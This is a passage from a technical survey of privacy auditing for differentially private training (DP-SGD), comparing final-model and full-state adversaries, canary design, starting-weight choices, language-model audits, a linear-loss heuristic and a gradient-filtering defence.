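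Grey-box testing also has limits. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes the method as sound but incomplete, meaning that a reported violation corresponds to a real coding error, but a clean result covers only the datasets and program paths the auditor tried. Developers must mark by hand which values should stay the same. The tool also needs control of the random number generator, which rules out some secure hardware sources and makes large distributed systems difficult to test. Because the basic check compares one run on each dataset with the same random draws, it does not measure how often a record enters a batch. A sampler that chose every record at twice the declared rate could pass, so a developer would still need to count how often records are chosen.

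## The case for an adversary who sees only the released model

Outside federated learning, organisations that train a model with DP-SGD usually release the finished model and keep the intermediate versions private. The adversary then sees one model instead of thousands of noisy updates. Researchers who audit against this adversary think the privacy proof assumes visible updates only because no better analysis exists. An audit doesn't need such an analysis, since it can measure an attack on the final model directly. Even Nasr and colleagues, whose tight 2023 audit relies on seeing the updates, call the final-model setting perhaps the most realistic one.

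A trainer can also make the narrower assumption true by withholding the checkpoints. This rules out attacks that need them, though whether it reduces leakage is a separate question. The trainer must also avoid publishing the running average of recent gradients that many optimizers keep, because it reveals information about the last noisy updates. Stored checkpoints must be deleted or closely guarded, since a thief who copies them gets much of what the full-state adversary has.

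An end-to-end audit also tests the software, because it runs the whole program, including the data loader and the batch sampler, and a serious fault in any part can affect the result. The auditor doesn't need to know how the program works inside, so, as Annamalai and colleagues point out, the same audit could test private training methods other than DP-SGD.

### What each kind of access allows

An attacker with the final weights can run the model on any input and compute gradients through it. The attacker usually scores a canary by the model's loss on it, but can also use the gradients to design a more revealing input, or measure how far the weights have moved in a chosen direction.

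If a service returns probabilities but not weights, the attacker can still compute the loss on the canary, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the canary's label. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues instead used ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. Both scores depend only on p, so a simple threshold produces the same errors with either. The transformation helps when the auditor fits normal curves to the scores. Jagielski and colleagues compared the model's output on the canary with its output on a blank input, which corrects for any general bias toward the canary's label.

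A service that returns only labels reveals less than one that returns probabilities. Suppose training on a mislabelled canary raises the probability of its wrong label from 0.1 to 0.3, while the correct label remains the most likely. The probabilities reveal the change, but the predicted label stays the same. The attacker may recover some of this information by submitting many slightly altered copies of the canary and counting how many receive that wrong label.

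If a language model returns only text, the attacker can prompt it with the beginning of a canary and check how closely the completion matches the rest. If the developer publishes only a fixed collection of generated text, the attacker cannot choose the prompts and has to look for traces of the canary in that collection.

The image audits below all use the loss, so their lower bounds apply to an adversary who sees the model's probabilities or weights, but not necessarily to one who sees only labels or text.

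### Training the same model many times

The standard audit of a final model repeatedly tests whether the auditor can guess if an input canary, typically a blank or mislabeled image, was in the training data. The auditor compares the loss on the canary across many models trained with it and many trained without it.

If the auditor tries many thresholds and keeps the best one, measuring the errors on the same scores will underestimate them, and the result is not strictly a valid lower bound. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this by training 1,000 models to choose the threshold and another 1,000 to measure the errors. Later audits commonly use one set of scores for both steps, which halves the number of models to train.

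### Poisoned records and fixed starting weights

Clipping was the first obstacle for these audits because it shortens the large gradients that an ordinary backdoor attack relies on to change the model. In such an attack, the attacker plants mislabeled images with, say, a white square in the corner. Jagielski and colleagues tried this attack on Fashion-MNIST and never got an audited ε above 0.11, even with no noise.

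"Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning: How Private is Private SGD?" describes a canary designed so that clipping would weaken it less. In logistic regression, the gradient for a record x is x multiplied by a number. Clipping can shrink that number but cannot change the direction of x. The canary therefore points in the direction in which the other records vary least, and has the label that the model considers least likely. The other records cause little random movement in that direction, so the canary's effect stands out. The audit inserts up to eight copies and divides the resulting ε by the number of copies, because the guarantee for a group of k records is k times weaker. For a small network trained on Purchase data with a theoretical ε of 4, the new attack gave an audited ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for a standard membership-inference attack, which tests for ordinary training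 records.

The starting weights made an even larger difference in some tests. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. On Fashion-MNIST with a theoretical ε of 8, the audited ε was between 0.07 and 0.53 with random starting weights, depending on the clipping limit. When every run started from the same weights, it rose to between 1.61 and 1.90. Without noise, the audited ε was at most 0.79 with random starting weights and 4.54 with fixed ones, the highest value that could be certified with 500 trials.

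An audit that fixes the initial weights can fairly be compared with the theoretical ε, because the proof holds for any initial weights, including ones the adversary knows. An attacker would also know them whenever a developer fine-tunes a public model. However, the effect of fixing them depends on the training. On the Purchase data, where training ran longer and used a higher learning rate, varying the amount of randomness in the initial weights hardly changed the result.

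In 2023, Nasr and colleagues obtained their query-only ε of about 1.6 with the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the theoretical ε was 8. The same procedure found much less leakage with their smaller network and with Purchase data, and none with random images, although the full-state audit had given about 7 in all four cases. The wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 was the most accurate model, at over 70% compared with under 50% for the smaller network and for Purchase. This suggests that the leakage a final-model audit finds depends on how well the network learns.

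The canary is hard to detect because of the noise, not because its trace in the final model is weak. When Nasr and colleagues tested clipping without noise, their audit measured an ε of 26.8 at a clipping limit of 1 and 41 at a limit of 10. The highest ε they could have measured with that number of models was 44.

### Choosing the starting weights

The largest increase came when Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the starting weights deliberately. They split each training set in half and trained a model on one half without differential privacy. For CIFAR-10, they trained the model on CIFAR-100, a related set of images, before training it on that half. They then ran DP-SGD on the other half, starting every run from that model's weights, with a blank image as the canary.

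The pre-trained model already fits ordinary images well, so their gradients are small, but the blank image still has a distinctive gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, five rounds of pre-training cut the average clipped gradient at the first step from 1.00 to 0.51, and the audited ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

An idealized case shows why this helps so much. Suppose every record takes part in every step, the other records' gradients are zero, and the canary's gradient always has length C and the same direction. After T steps on n records, the canary has shifted the final weights by TηC/n, and the accumulated noise in that direction has standard deviation √T·σηC/n. The shift divided by the noise is √T/σ, exactly the μ that composition gives for the full list of updates, so the final weights leak as much as the whole training history. In real training the final weights leak less, because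 the other gradients are not zero and the canary's gradient changes as the model learns.

The table gives average audited values over five repetitions. In the "random" rows, every run started from the same randomly chosen weights.

| Data and starting weights | Theoretical ε = 1 | Theoretical ε = 2 | Theoretical ε = 4 | Theoretical ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 3.41 |
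| MNIST, pre-trained | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 4.96 |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro describe these as results for the full datasets, although they trained the models with DP-SGD on only half of each, 30,000 images for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10. When they trained on just 1,000 records, the audited ε at a theoretical ε of 10 rose to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. With a smaller dataset, there are fewer other gradients to obscure the canary.

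The clipping limit, C, matters too. The noise grows in proportion to C, and a gradient canary always has length C, but an image's gradient may be shorter. If an image canary's gradient has length 1 and C is 10, its effect in each step is only a tenth of what the proof allows for. Annamalai and De Cristofaro found less leakage at C = 10, but the extra noise also made the models less accurate.

Part of the increase since 2020 comes from a change in statistical method. Each estimate in the table uses 100 models trained with the canary and 100 without. With the direct conversion that Jagielski and colleagues used, even a perfect attack on this many models could certify an ε of only about 3.3. The higher values depend on the Gaussian conversion. The comparison between random and pre-trained starts is safer evidence because both used the same conversion and the same number of models.

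### A different kind of power

Annamalai and De Cristofaro call their audit black-box, and the attack needs only the finished model's loss on one image. But the auditor also controls the model's initial parameters, and in these experiments had tens of thousands of records similar to the private ones. The two axes of observation and insertion do not account for these advantages.

One defence of assuming that the starting weights suit the attack is that the proof permits any starting weights. Another is that developers often fine-tune public models. How realistic the assumption is depends on who supplies the starting model. An attacker who publishes a pre-trained model for others to fine-tune can choose its weights. A public model may also suit the attack by accident if its makers trained it on similar data. A developer who starts from secret random weights gives the attacker no such opportunity.

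The choice of initial weights matters less when DP-SGD trains only the last layer of a pre-trained network, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. For a large network fine-tuned this way on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 10, Annamalai and De Cristofaro report audited ε values of 9.19 with a random last layer and 9.33 with a pre-trained one. Their introduction gives lower values, 7.69 and 8.30, for what appears to be the same comparison.

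Some single repetitions of the last-layer audit gave estimates above the theoretical ε, the highest being 1.37 at a theoretical ε of 1. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute this to variation between repetitions, not to a privacy violation. An auditor who had run only that repetition might have wrongly reported a bug.

### Searching for better queries and canaries

An auditor can test the model on an input other than the canary. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the model's behaviour on any input, and training on a canary may change the model's answer to some other image more clearly than its answer to the canary. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (Yoon, Jeung and No, December 2024) used this idea to improve the attack without choosing the starting weights.

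They trained models with and without a blank-image canary, then adjusted the pixels of a test image, starting from the canary, to separate the two groups' losses as far as possible. They measured the leakage on a separate set of models so that chance differences among the models used to design the image would not inflate the result. On MNIST at a theoretical ε of 10, the best test image raised the audited ε from 4.385 to 4.914. At a theoretical ε of 1, the audited ε rose only from 0.212 to 0.232, an increase far smaller than the variation between repetitions.

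Yoon and colleagues assume that the adversary has the final weights, as with an openly released model. The adversary needs the weights to design the image, but the last stage uses only losses. An attacker who could train similar models might therefore use them to design the image, then use it against a service that returns probabilities.

The number of models may matter as much as the new test image. Even with the ordinary canary loss, Yoon and colleagues estimated 4.385, while Annamalai and De Cristofaro estimated 3.41 from a random start. Both teams used MNIST and the same network design, but Yoon and colleagues trained 1,024 models per estimate instead of 200, which narrows the confidence limits.

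*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) improves the canaries instead, for audits that use a single training run. Such an audit includes or leaves out each of many canaries by a coin flip, then counts how many the attacker classifies correctly. The method works backwards through training to find pixel changes that make the canaries easier to detect. With the stronger of two scoring procedures, the optimized images gave lower bounds on ε several times higher than earlier canaries did. But the earlier bounds were low, with random canaries giving an average audited ε of only 0.477 in one fine-tuning test where the theoretical ε was 8.

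### Audits of language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of the blank image. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 with differential privacy on PersonaChat, a set of conversations. For canaries, it used tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that never occurred in those conversations. The results were similar to those for images. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) also built canaries from new tokens to audit a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the Enron emails at theoretical ε values of 4 and 8.

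Ordinary records have little effect on the parameters specific to unused tokens, which makes those tokens good canaries but poor imitations of a real person's data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* instead uses emails written by a language model at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. These emails are unusual but still resemble text. The paper's main experiments fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries inserted and another 3,000 held back for comparison.

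These experiments compare several kinds of access to the same model. When the auditor can see the model's likelihoods, the score is the canary's log-probability after fine-tuning minus its log-probability before, which corrects for text that was already likely. To attack completions, the auditor gives the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and counts the edits needed to turn the next ten tokens it generates into the correct ones. Very unusual canaries worked best for the likelihood score, while more natural ones were easier to reconstruct.

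To simulate an adversary who sees only generated text, the auditor generated 100,000 emails with the fine-tuned model, trained a second model on them, and used the second model to compute the likelihood score. A canary can slightly change the wording of many emails without appearing in any, and the second model accumulates those changes. This attack was much stronger than an earlier one that counted pairs of adjacent tokens. It could reconstruct parts of some canaries, but it still detected far less than attacks with direct access to the model.

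These comparisons do not show how close a text-only audit can get to a theoretical ε, because the main experiments trained without differential privacy and usually repeated each canary ten times. A smaller test used DP-SGD, but with so little noise that the theoretical μ was about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often each record was used in training. Either value allows almost perfect detection. Only the new canaries produced an audited μ above 1.35, which is roughly the point at which an attacker detects 75% of canaries with a 25% false positive rate.

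All of these audits require someone to plant canaries before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using identifiers already in the training data. For each one, the auditor generates several new identifiers of the same kind, then guesses which of the full set, including the original, the model trained on. If δ is zero and replacing one identifier changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, the chance of a correct guess among c candidates is at most e^ε/(e^ε + c − 1). With ten candidates and ε = 1, that limit is 23%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. The auditor can apply this test to a finished model without retraining it, but must know which identifiers its training data contained.

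### Efficient, end-to-end and tight

The main objection to final-model audits is that they can miss bugs. Annamalai and colleagues say an audit should be end-to-end, tight and efficient. An efficient audit runs the training program only a few times, ideally once or twice.

| Audit of DP-SGD | Training runs per estimate | End-to-end | Audited ε | Theoretical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, step by step, CIFAR-10 | About 2 | No | 7.09 | 8 |
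| Nasr and colleagues, final model, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | Yes | About 1.6 | 8 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, MNIST | 200 | Yes, with chosen starting weights | 6.48 | 10 |
| Yoon and colleagues, MNIST | 1,024 | Yes | 4.91 | 10 |

In a review of literature collected in January 2025, Annamalai and colleagues found no DP-SGD audit that was efficient, end-to-end and tight. Only Feng and Tramèr's logistic-regression audit was both tight and end-to-end. According to Annamalai and De Cristofaro, it used tampered pre-trained models, so its adversary also had to control the starting weights. The best single-run audit gave an empirical ε of only about 4.5 against a theoretical ε of 8, even though its adversary inserted gradients and saw every update.

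Annamalai and colleagues recommend first working on two slightly stronger adversaries: one who sees only the final model but can insert gradients, and one who sees every update but can insert only ordinary records. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) had already used the first approach, because a worst-case input canary is especially hard to find without access to the intermediate models.

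The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results indicate how large a fault must be for a final-model audit to detect it. Suppose a program's claimed ε is 1 but its true ε is 4. With pre-trained starting weights, the audit would give about 1.9 on MNIST or 1.4 on CIFAR-10, and either result would reveal the fault because it exceeds 1. With random starting weights, the audit would give 0.6 or 0.2, and the program would pass. If the true ε were 2, the program would pass with either set of starting weights.

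The final-model audit has an advantage when the fault is outside the clipping and the noise. The step-by-step audit misses the broken sampler in the earlier example, where the claimed ε was 1.26 and the true μ was 25. If the affected record is the canary and only a tenth of this μ is detectable from the final model, the final-model audit would still find μ = 2.5, or an ε of about 13.

The strongest final-model results do not yet demonstrate this advantage. Annamalai and De Cristofaro and Yoon and colleagues all used the entire dataset in every step, because random batches make the statistics harder. Their audits left the program unmodified but had no random batch selection to test. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether a final-model audit can be tight with random batches and realistic data.

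## The case for using measured leakage as evidence of privacy

Training with a small theoretical ε usually lowers accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Modi and colleagues cite a best result of about 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1, while accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. That is a weak guarantee, because at ε = 8 one extra record can make an outcome about 3,000 times more likely. Some developers use a much larger ε. According to Nasr and colleagues (2021), Carlini and colleagues trained language models with an ε of 10⁵ in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) and argued that this might be safe in practice because the leakage they measured was small.

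When the theoretical ε is this large, the proof rules out almost no attacks, so some researchers measure what a realistic adversary can recover. If good attacks on the finished model recover little, these researchers count that as evidence of privacy and use it to compare training methods.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, provide some of the best support for using measured leakage as evidence of privacy, although their paper is mainly a warning about it. They compared DP-SGD with five defences that have no privacy proof, using CIFAR-10 models with at least 88% accuracy. To reach that accuracy with DP-SGD, they gave up a meaningful privacy guarantee. One DP-SGD model had 91% accuracy with ε above 10⁸, and another had 88% with ε above 3,000. They then measured the share of canaries an attacker could identify at a false positive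 rate of 0.1%.

DP-SGD leaked the least. The attack's true positive rate was at least 5.5 times higher against the other defences about as accurate as the 91% DP-SGD model. The best of the five other defences leaked ten times as much as the 88% DP-SGD model and was slightly less accurate. The theoretical ε did not reflect this protection. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack tailored to DP-SGD's final model that beat the standard one, but a better attack could change the ranking.

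### The linear-loss heuristic

Measuring leakage takes many training runs. *The Last Iterate Advantage* offers a formula that estimates the leakage of the final model before training starts. The formula is exact if every record's loss is a linear function of the model's parameters. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so a record moves the parameters by the same amount and in the same direction each time it enters a batch.

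The formula needs only the number of training steps T, the sampling probability q and the noise level σ, measured relative to the clipping limit as before. If the clipping limit is the unit of length, the canary adds at most 1 to the gradient sum whenever it is in the batch. The number of batches it enters follows the binomial distribution Binomial(T, q). Each step also adds noise with variance σ², so the total noise has variance σ²T. To detect the canary, the adversary has to distinguish

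with the canary: P = Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)  from  without the canary: Q = N(0, σ²T).

The other records' gradients are also fixed, and the proof assumes the adversary knows which of those records were in each batch, so the adversary can subtract their contribution. After this subtraction, directions perpendicular to the canary's gradient contain only noise.

For any ε, the required δ is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε·Q(S) or Q(S) − e^ε·P(S) over all sets of outcomes S. A short program then searches for the ε that gives the desired δ. For linear losses, this ε is provably correct, and no smaller ε would be, because a dataset whose other gradients are all zero leaks exactly this much. Applying the result to neural networks is heuristic because their losses are not linear.

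The heuristic ε is never higher than the ε from composition, and the difference comes from hiding the steps that included the canary. For example, if training runs for 1,000 steps with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.2, and the canary enters one batch, an adversary who sees every update finds one score five standard deviations above the noise. In the final model, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 · √1,000 ≈ 6.3, so the canary's contribution is 0.16 standard deviations.

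With more noise in each step, seeing the updates helps the adversary much less. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps with 1% sampling and σ = 4, a Gaussian approximation gives a μ of 0.254 for the full list of updates and 0.250 for the final model. If every record takes part in every step, the binomial count is always T and the two values are equal, as in the idealized case from the previous section. The heuristic therefore gives no reduction for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro or by Yoon and colleagues, which used the whole dataset in every step.

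*The Last Iterate Advantage* models training with a linear loss, which is odd because a linear loss has no minimum, so training would never settle. The paper uses it because existing audits find the most leakage when the canary's gradient is constant and independent of the other records' gradients, as it is with a linear loss. Linear losses are also the worst case when every record takes part in every step, and they are simple enough to solve exactly.

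### How the heuristic compares with proofs and audits

The experiments behind the heuristic involved training 512 CIFAR-10 models with a canary and 512 without, and fine-tuning Gemma 2. The attack on Gemma 2 required the model's weights because it looked for changes in the parameters that represent the unused tokens.

| Model | Batch size | Theoretical ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
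| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, PersonaChat | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The experimenters chose the noise to keep the heuristic ε roughly constant across batch sizes, so the audited ε is more informative. For Gemma 2, the theoretical ε more than tripled as the batches shrank, but the audited ε stayed at about 2, and the model predicted text about equally well. *The Last Iterate Advantage* presents this as a challenge to the usual advice to train privately with large batches.

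The evidence for that conclusion is limited. In the first Gemma 2 row, the true leakage of the final model could be anywhere between about 2.1 and 8. An attack that finds so little of the possible leakage might also miss an increase. A developer who switched to the smallest batches would give up a proven ε of 8 for a proven ε of 26, with only the heuristic and a loose audit as reassurance.

The paper also describes the heuristic as predictive of audit results, but the table shows only that no audit of a realistically trained model exceeded it. Most of the heuristic's value as a prediction depends on whether better attacks come close to it. The audited ε came close in an artificial test with a gradient canary, zero gradients for all other records, and 100,000 runs each with and without the canary. That test confirms the formula where its assumption holds, but does not show that the assumption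 suits neural networks.

The paper says that heuristics cannot replace rigorous analysis. It recommends using the formula to choose settings before training, and as a target for auditors, who should try to exceed the heuristic ε, and for theorists, who should try to prove a bound that matches it.

### A regulariser that breaks the heuristic

The heuristic can underestimate leakage even in a very simple model. A regulariser is an extra term in the training objective, usually one that keeps the parameters small. DP-SGD doesn't clip the regulariser's gradient, because that gradient doesn't depend on the private data.

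In a model with a single parameter m, a linear loss for the canary, a learning rate of 1 and the regulariser ½αm², each step multiplies the old value of m by 1 − α, then adds the new gradient and noise. With α = 0, m keeps the full contribution of every step, and the model is the linear one above. With α = 1, the final value of m depends only on the last step.

Intermediate values of α weaken both the canary's earlier contributions and the earlier noise. These effects nearly cancel. With three steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the heuristic gives an ε of 2.222 for all three steps and 2.182 for a single step. With α = 0.5, the true ε is at least 2.274, higher than either heuristic value.

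This can happen, for example, when the canary enters only the last two batches. With α = 0, the canary moves the final parameter by 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of √3, so the shift is 1.15 standard deviations. With α = 1, the shift is exactly 1 standard deviation. With α = 0.5, the canary contributes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but the noise has a standard deviation of only √(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) ≈ 1.15, so the shift rises to 1.31 standard deviations.

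The excess in this example is about 2%. In a wider search over the number of steps and the sampling rate, the heuristic was usually higher than the true ε for α = 0.5, and the largest excess was about 3%. The counterexample therefore rules out using the heuristic as a proof, even for simple convex losses, but only slightly weakens it as an estimate. Losses designed to store the whole training history in the final parameters can cause much larger errors.

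### Audited ε as a design target

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed that algorithm designers try to lower the audited ε while preserving accuracy and the theoretical ε. They define the audited ε as the largest ε that any attack in a chosen collection can demonstrate, over all datasets and canaries. The collection depends on the threat model, and they focus on a hidden-state adversary who inserts ordinary inputs. New attacks join the collection as researchers invent them, which can raise an existing algorithm's measured ε but never lower it.

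They lower the audited ε by adding a filter to DP-SGD:

1. When a record enters a batch, the program gives it a score based on its gradient. The main experiments use the gradient's largest absolute entry.
2. After each pass through the data, the program drops the records with the highest scores in each class. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, it drops five per class.
3. A dropped record contributes a zero gradient for the rest of training.

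Over 100 passes, the filter drops 5,000 records, which is 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

Filtering can easily break a privacy proof. If adding one record changes which other records the filter drops, two datasets that began as neighbours could end up differing in many records. Modi and colleagues prevent this by requiring that a record's score depend only on that record and the privately trained model, not on, say, the dataset's average gradient.

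Suppose the records in one class have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a neighbouring dataset also contains a canary with a score of 8. Dropping the two highest-scoring records leaves 5 and 3 in the first dataset, and 7, 5 and 3 in the second. The datasets still differ in one record, but it is now the record with a score of 7 instead of the canary. They differ in one record whatever the scores are and however many records are dropped.

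The composition proof allows a new pair of neighbouring datasets at each step, and the filter is one way of choosing that pair, so the theoretical ε stays the same. The argument requires an algorithm that treats records alike regardless of their order, which excludes DP-FTRL.

### Why the audited values fall to near zero

The filter sharply reduced the audited ε. The table shows results for small convolutional networks with a theoretical ε of 10. Jagielski and colleagues designed the last canary to withstand clipping.

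| Canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially altered image | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Clipping-resistant canary | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all six comparisons. In a separate test on Purchase data, it fell more, from 87.7% to 83.1%.

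Auditors design canaries to be unusual, and unusual records tend to have large gradients, so the filter removes them early. A canary optimised without regard to the filter lasted about six of the 100 passes, and more than 90 further passes of updates and noise then obscured its contribution. The near-zero values therefore show that the program dropped the canary, not that DP-SGD leaks less about the records it keeps.

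Earlier research had found that removing the most exposed records can make others more vulnerable, so Modi and colleagues looked for leakage through other records. They trained 1,000 filtered MNIST models, half with a blank canary, and checked the loss on every training image. Every image gave a lower audited ε than the canary had without the filter. As they describe the experiment, though, the two groups of models differed only in the canary. The losses on the other images can therefore show whether the canary was present, but not how much the model leaks about those images.

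They also tried to design a canary that would evade the filter, by penalising gradients above the cut-off during optimisation. The most evasive canary lasted about 17 passes. Its audited ε was 1.96 without the filter and 0 with it, compared with 2.45 and 0.65 for the original canary. The redesign weakened the attack, but they tried only one search method.

The table's values also call for caution because they come from 400 models per audit, the Gaussian conversion, and thresholds chosen on the same models that the audit then scores. A stricter audit, which used half the models to choose the threshold and avoided the Gaussian conversion, found very little leakage even without the filter. For a blank canary at a theoretical ε of 10, it measured 0.18 on MNIST without the filter and 0 with it. On the small CIFAR-10 network it measured 0 in both cases, so it could not show any benefit from filtering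 there.

The filter also affects some groups more than others. In a version of MNIST where colour marked a minority within each class, the filter dropped every minority image when the minority was 0.5% of the class. When the minority was 25%, the filter dropped 3–4% of minority images and about 1% of the rest. Without the filter, a minority canary gave an audited ε of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for a majority canary. The filter may therefore discard the data of the people most exposed to an attack.

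### Gradient attacks with access to the training history

The filter did much worse against adversaries who could insert gradients and had access to the training history. In one attack, the adversary first studied a separate training run to learn how large a gradient could be before the filter removed it, then inserted 500 identical gradient canaries just below that cut-off. The audited ε for the whole group was 27.26, with or without the filter.

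In a second attack, the filter increased the leakage. The adversary inserted 500 canaries of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 pointing the opposite way. The two groups add up to zero, so they largely mask each other. With its settings, the filter could remove only the larger gradients, which exposed the smaller ones. The audited ε rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it.

These values measure the leakage of a group of hundreds of records, so they do not contradict a theoretical ε of 10 for one record. Still, 27.26 is close to the highest value that the Gaussian conversion can give with 200 models on each side, which suggests that the attacks were almost perfect.

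The second attack depends on knowing the filter's settings. When Modi and colleagues used groups of 10 and 5 canaries, the filter removed both groups and the audited ε was 0. They couldn't reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs because they couldn't control the size of the inputs' gradients throughout training. They point out that a trainer can often block such attacks by computing all the gradients itself and keeping the checkpoints private. This defense isn't available in a federated system whose clients can send arbitrary updates.

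### Weak attacks and misleading evaluations

Nasr and colleagues stressed in 2021 that a low audited ε may reflect a weak attack rather than a pessimistic bound. Their stronger attacks confirmed this for an adversary with every power the proof allows. They concluded that choosing a very large ε and hoping for negligible leakage is, in general, unjustified.

They were more cautious about realistic adversaries. Attacks limited to ordinary inputs still fell far short of the theoretical ε, and the researchers thought better attacks were unlikely to close the gap entirely. But they warned that stronger adversaries might always succeed more often. In the earlier Purchase audit by Jagielski and colleagues, anyone who treated the standard attack's result as the model's leakage would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

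Aerni and colleagues show how such mistakes happen. Many evaluations of privacy defences average the attack's success over a whole dataset, which can hide a complete failure for one person. They illustrate this with a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person's record is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 records, the attacker's true positive rate would exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would appear almost perfectly private.

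Averaging also hides leakage in real models, though less severely. Using 20,000 CIFAR-10 models trained without a defence, Aerni and colleagues found that an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate identified 4% of training images on average, but the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. Privacy audits largely avoid this problem because they test canaries chosen to be vulnerable.

A second problem with audits is that the attack may not suit the defence. HAMP, one of the five defences in the comparison, scrambles the model's confidence scores but leaves the predicted labels unchanged. A standard confidence-based attack identified 2.1% of training images at a 0.1% false positive rate. An attack that used only the predicted labels for slightly altered copies of each image identified almost three times as many.

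The canary also has to suit the defence. SELENA, another of the five, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. The prediction for each record comes only from models that never saw it. Its developers proved that this prediction, taken alone, reveals nothing about whether the record was in the training set. But a similar record can carry that information into the final model. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries when they were used alone and 52.7% when a correctly labelled duplicate could also be in the training data.

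Modi and colleagues heeded the warning about unsuitable attacks and tested their filter against the label-only attack that had broken HAMP. In training without differential privacy, the attack identified 28.5% of mislabelled canaries under HAMP and 0.95% with the filter. That rules out one known weakness, but the attack targets defences that hide confidence scores, whereas the filter removes unusual records. A more relevant test would use a canary that looks ordinary to the filter but still leaves a detectable trace, and they report only one attempt to create one.

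They say that their measure shows how well a model withstands existing attacks and "is not a formal security guarantee against all possible privacy attacks". They leave open whether the near-zero values mean that the filtered algorithm leaks less than the theory predicts or that auditors need new tests.

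## Which matters more, seeing the updates or inserting gradients

For a CIFAR-10 model with a theoretical ε of 8, an auditor who saw every update and inserted gradients found an ε of about 7, while an auditor who saw only the finished model and inserted an ordinary image found about 1.6. The audits differed in both what the auditor saw and what the auditor inserted, so the two results don't show which one accounts for the difference.

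In 2021, Nasr and colleagues used the six settings listed earlier to try to separate the effects of the adversary's powers. Their results suggested that inserting gradients mattered more than seeing the updates, but later experiments made that conclusion less clear.

### Six adversaries, from queries to a crafted dataset

The 2021 experiments trained small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase data, with theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. Testing every combination of adversary powers would have taken too much computation, so the team tested six.

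The weakest adversary can only query the finished model and uses the model's loss on a random record as the score. On CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 4, this attack gave an audited ε of 0.31. On MNIST it did little better than guessing, perhaps because handwritten digits are so alike that adding one more hardly changes the model.

A stronger adversary still sees only the finished model but can craft the record. This adversary trains several models on similar data, then alters an ordinary record to raise those models' average loss. The audited ε rose on all three datasets, to within roughly a factor of ten of the theoretical value.

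The team then showed the adversary every intermediate model and kept the same kind of crafted record. The adversary computed the record's loss on each model and used the average or the maximum as the score. The extra access barely improved the attack. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole training history.

The intermediate models became more useful when the adversary could also change the inserted record at every step. The adversary fixes a query record, which never enters the training set, and at each step crafts a new training record to shift the model's loss on it. To do this, the adversary simulates one training step on a candidate, measures the effect on the query record, and works backwards from that effect to improve the candidate. On Purchase data with a theoretical ε of 2, the audited ε rose from 0.25 to 0.37. Nasr and colleagues called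 this ability to adapt the missing key to exploiting the intermediate models.

An adversary who inserts gradients doesn't need a record. The adversary notes which parameters change least during the first steps, then spreads a gradient of length C evenly across them, with alternating signs. Real records rarely move those parameters, so the pattern stands out. The distinguisher looks for it in each update and combines the evidence from all the steps. At a theoretical ε of 1, the audited ε was 0.3, and the gap widened at higher theoretical values.

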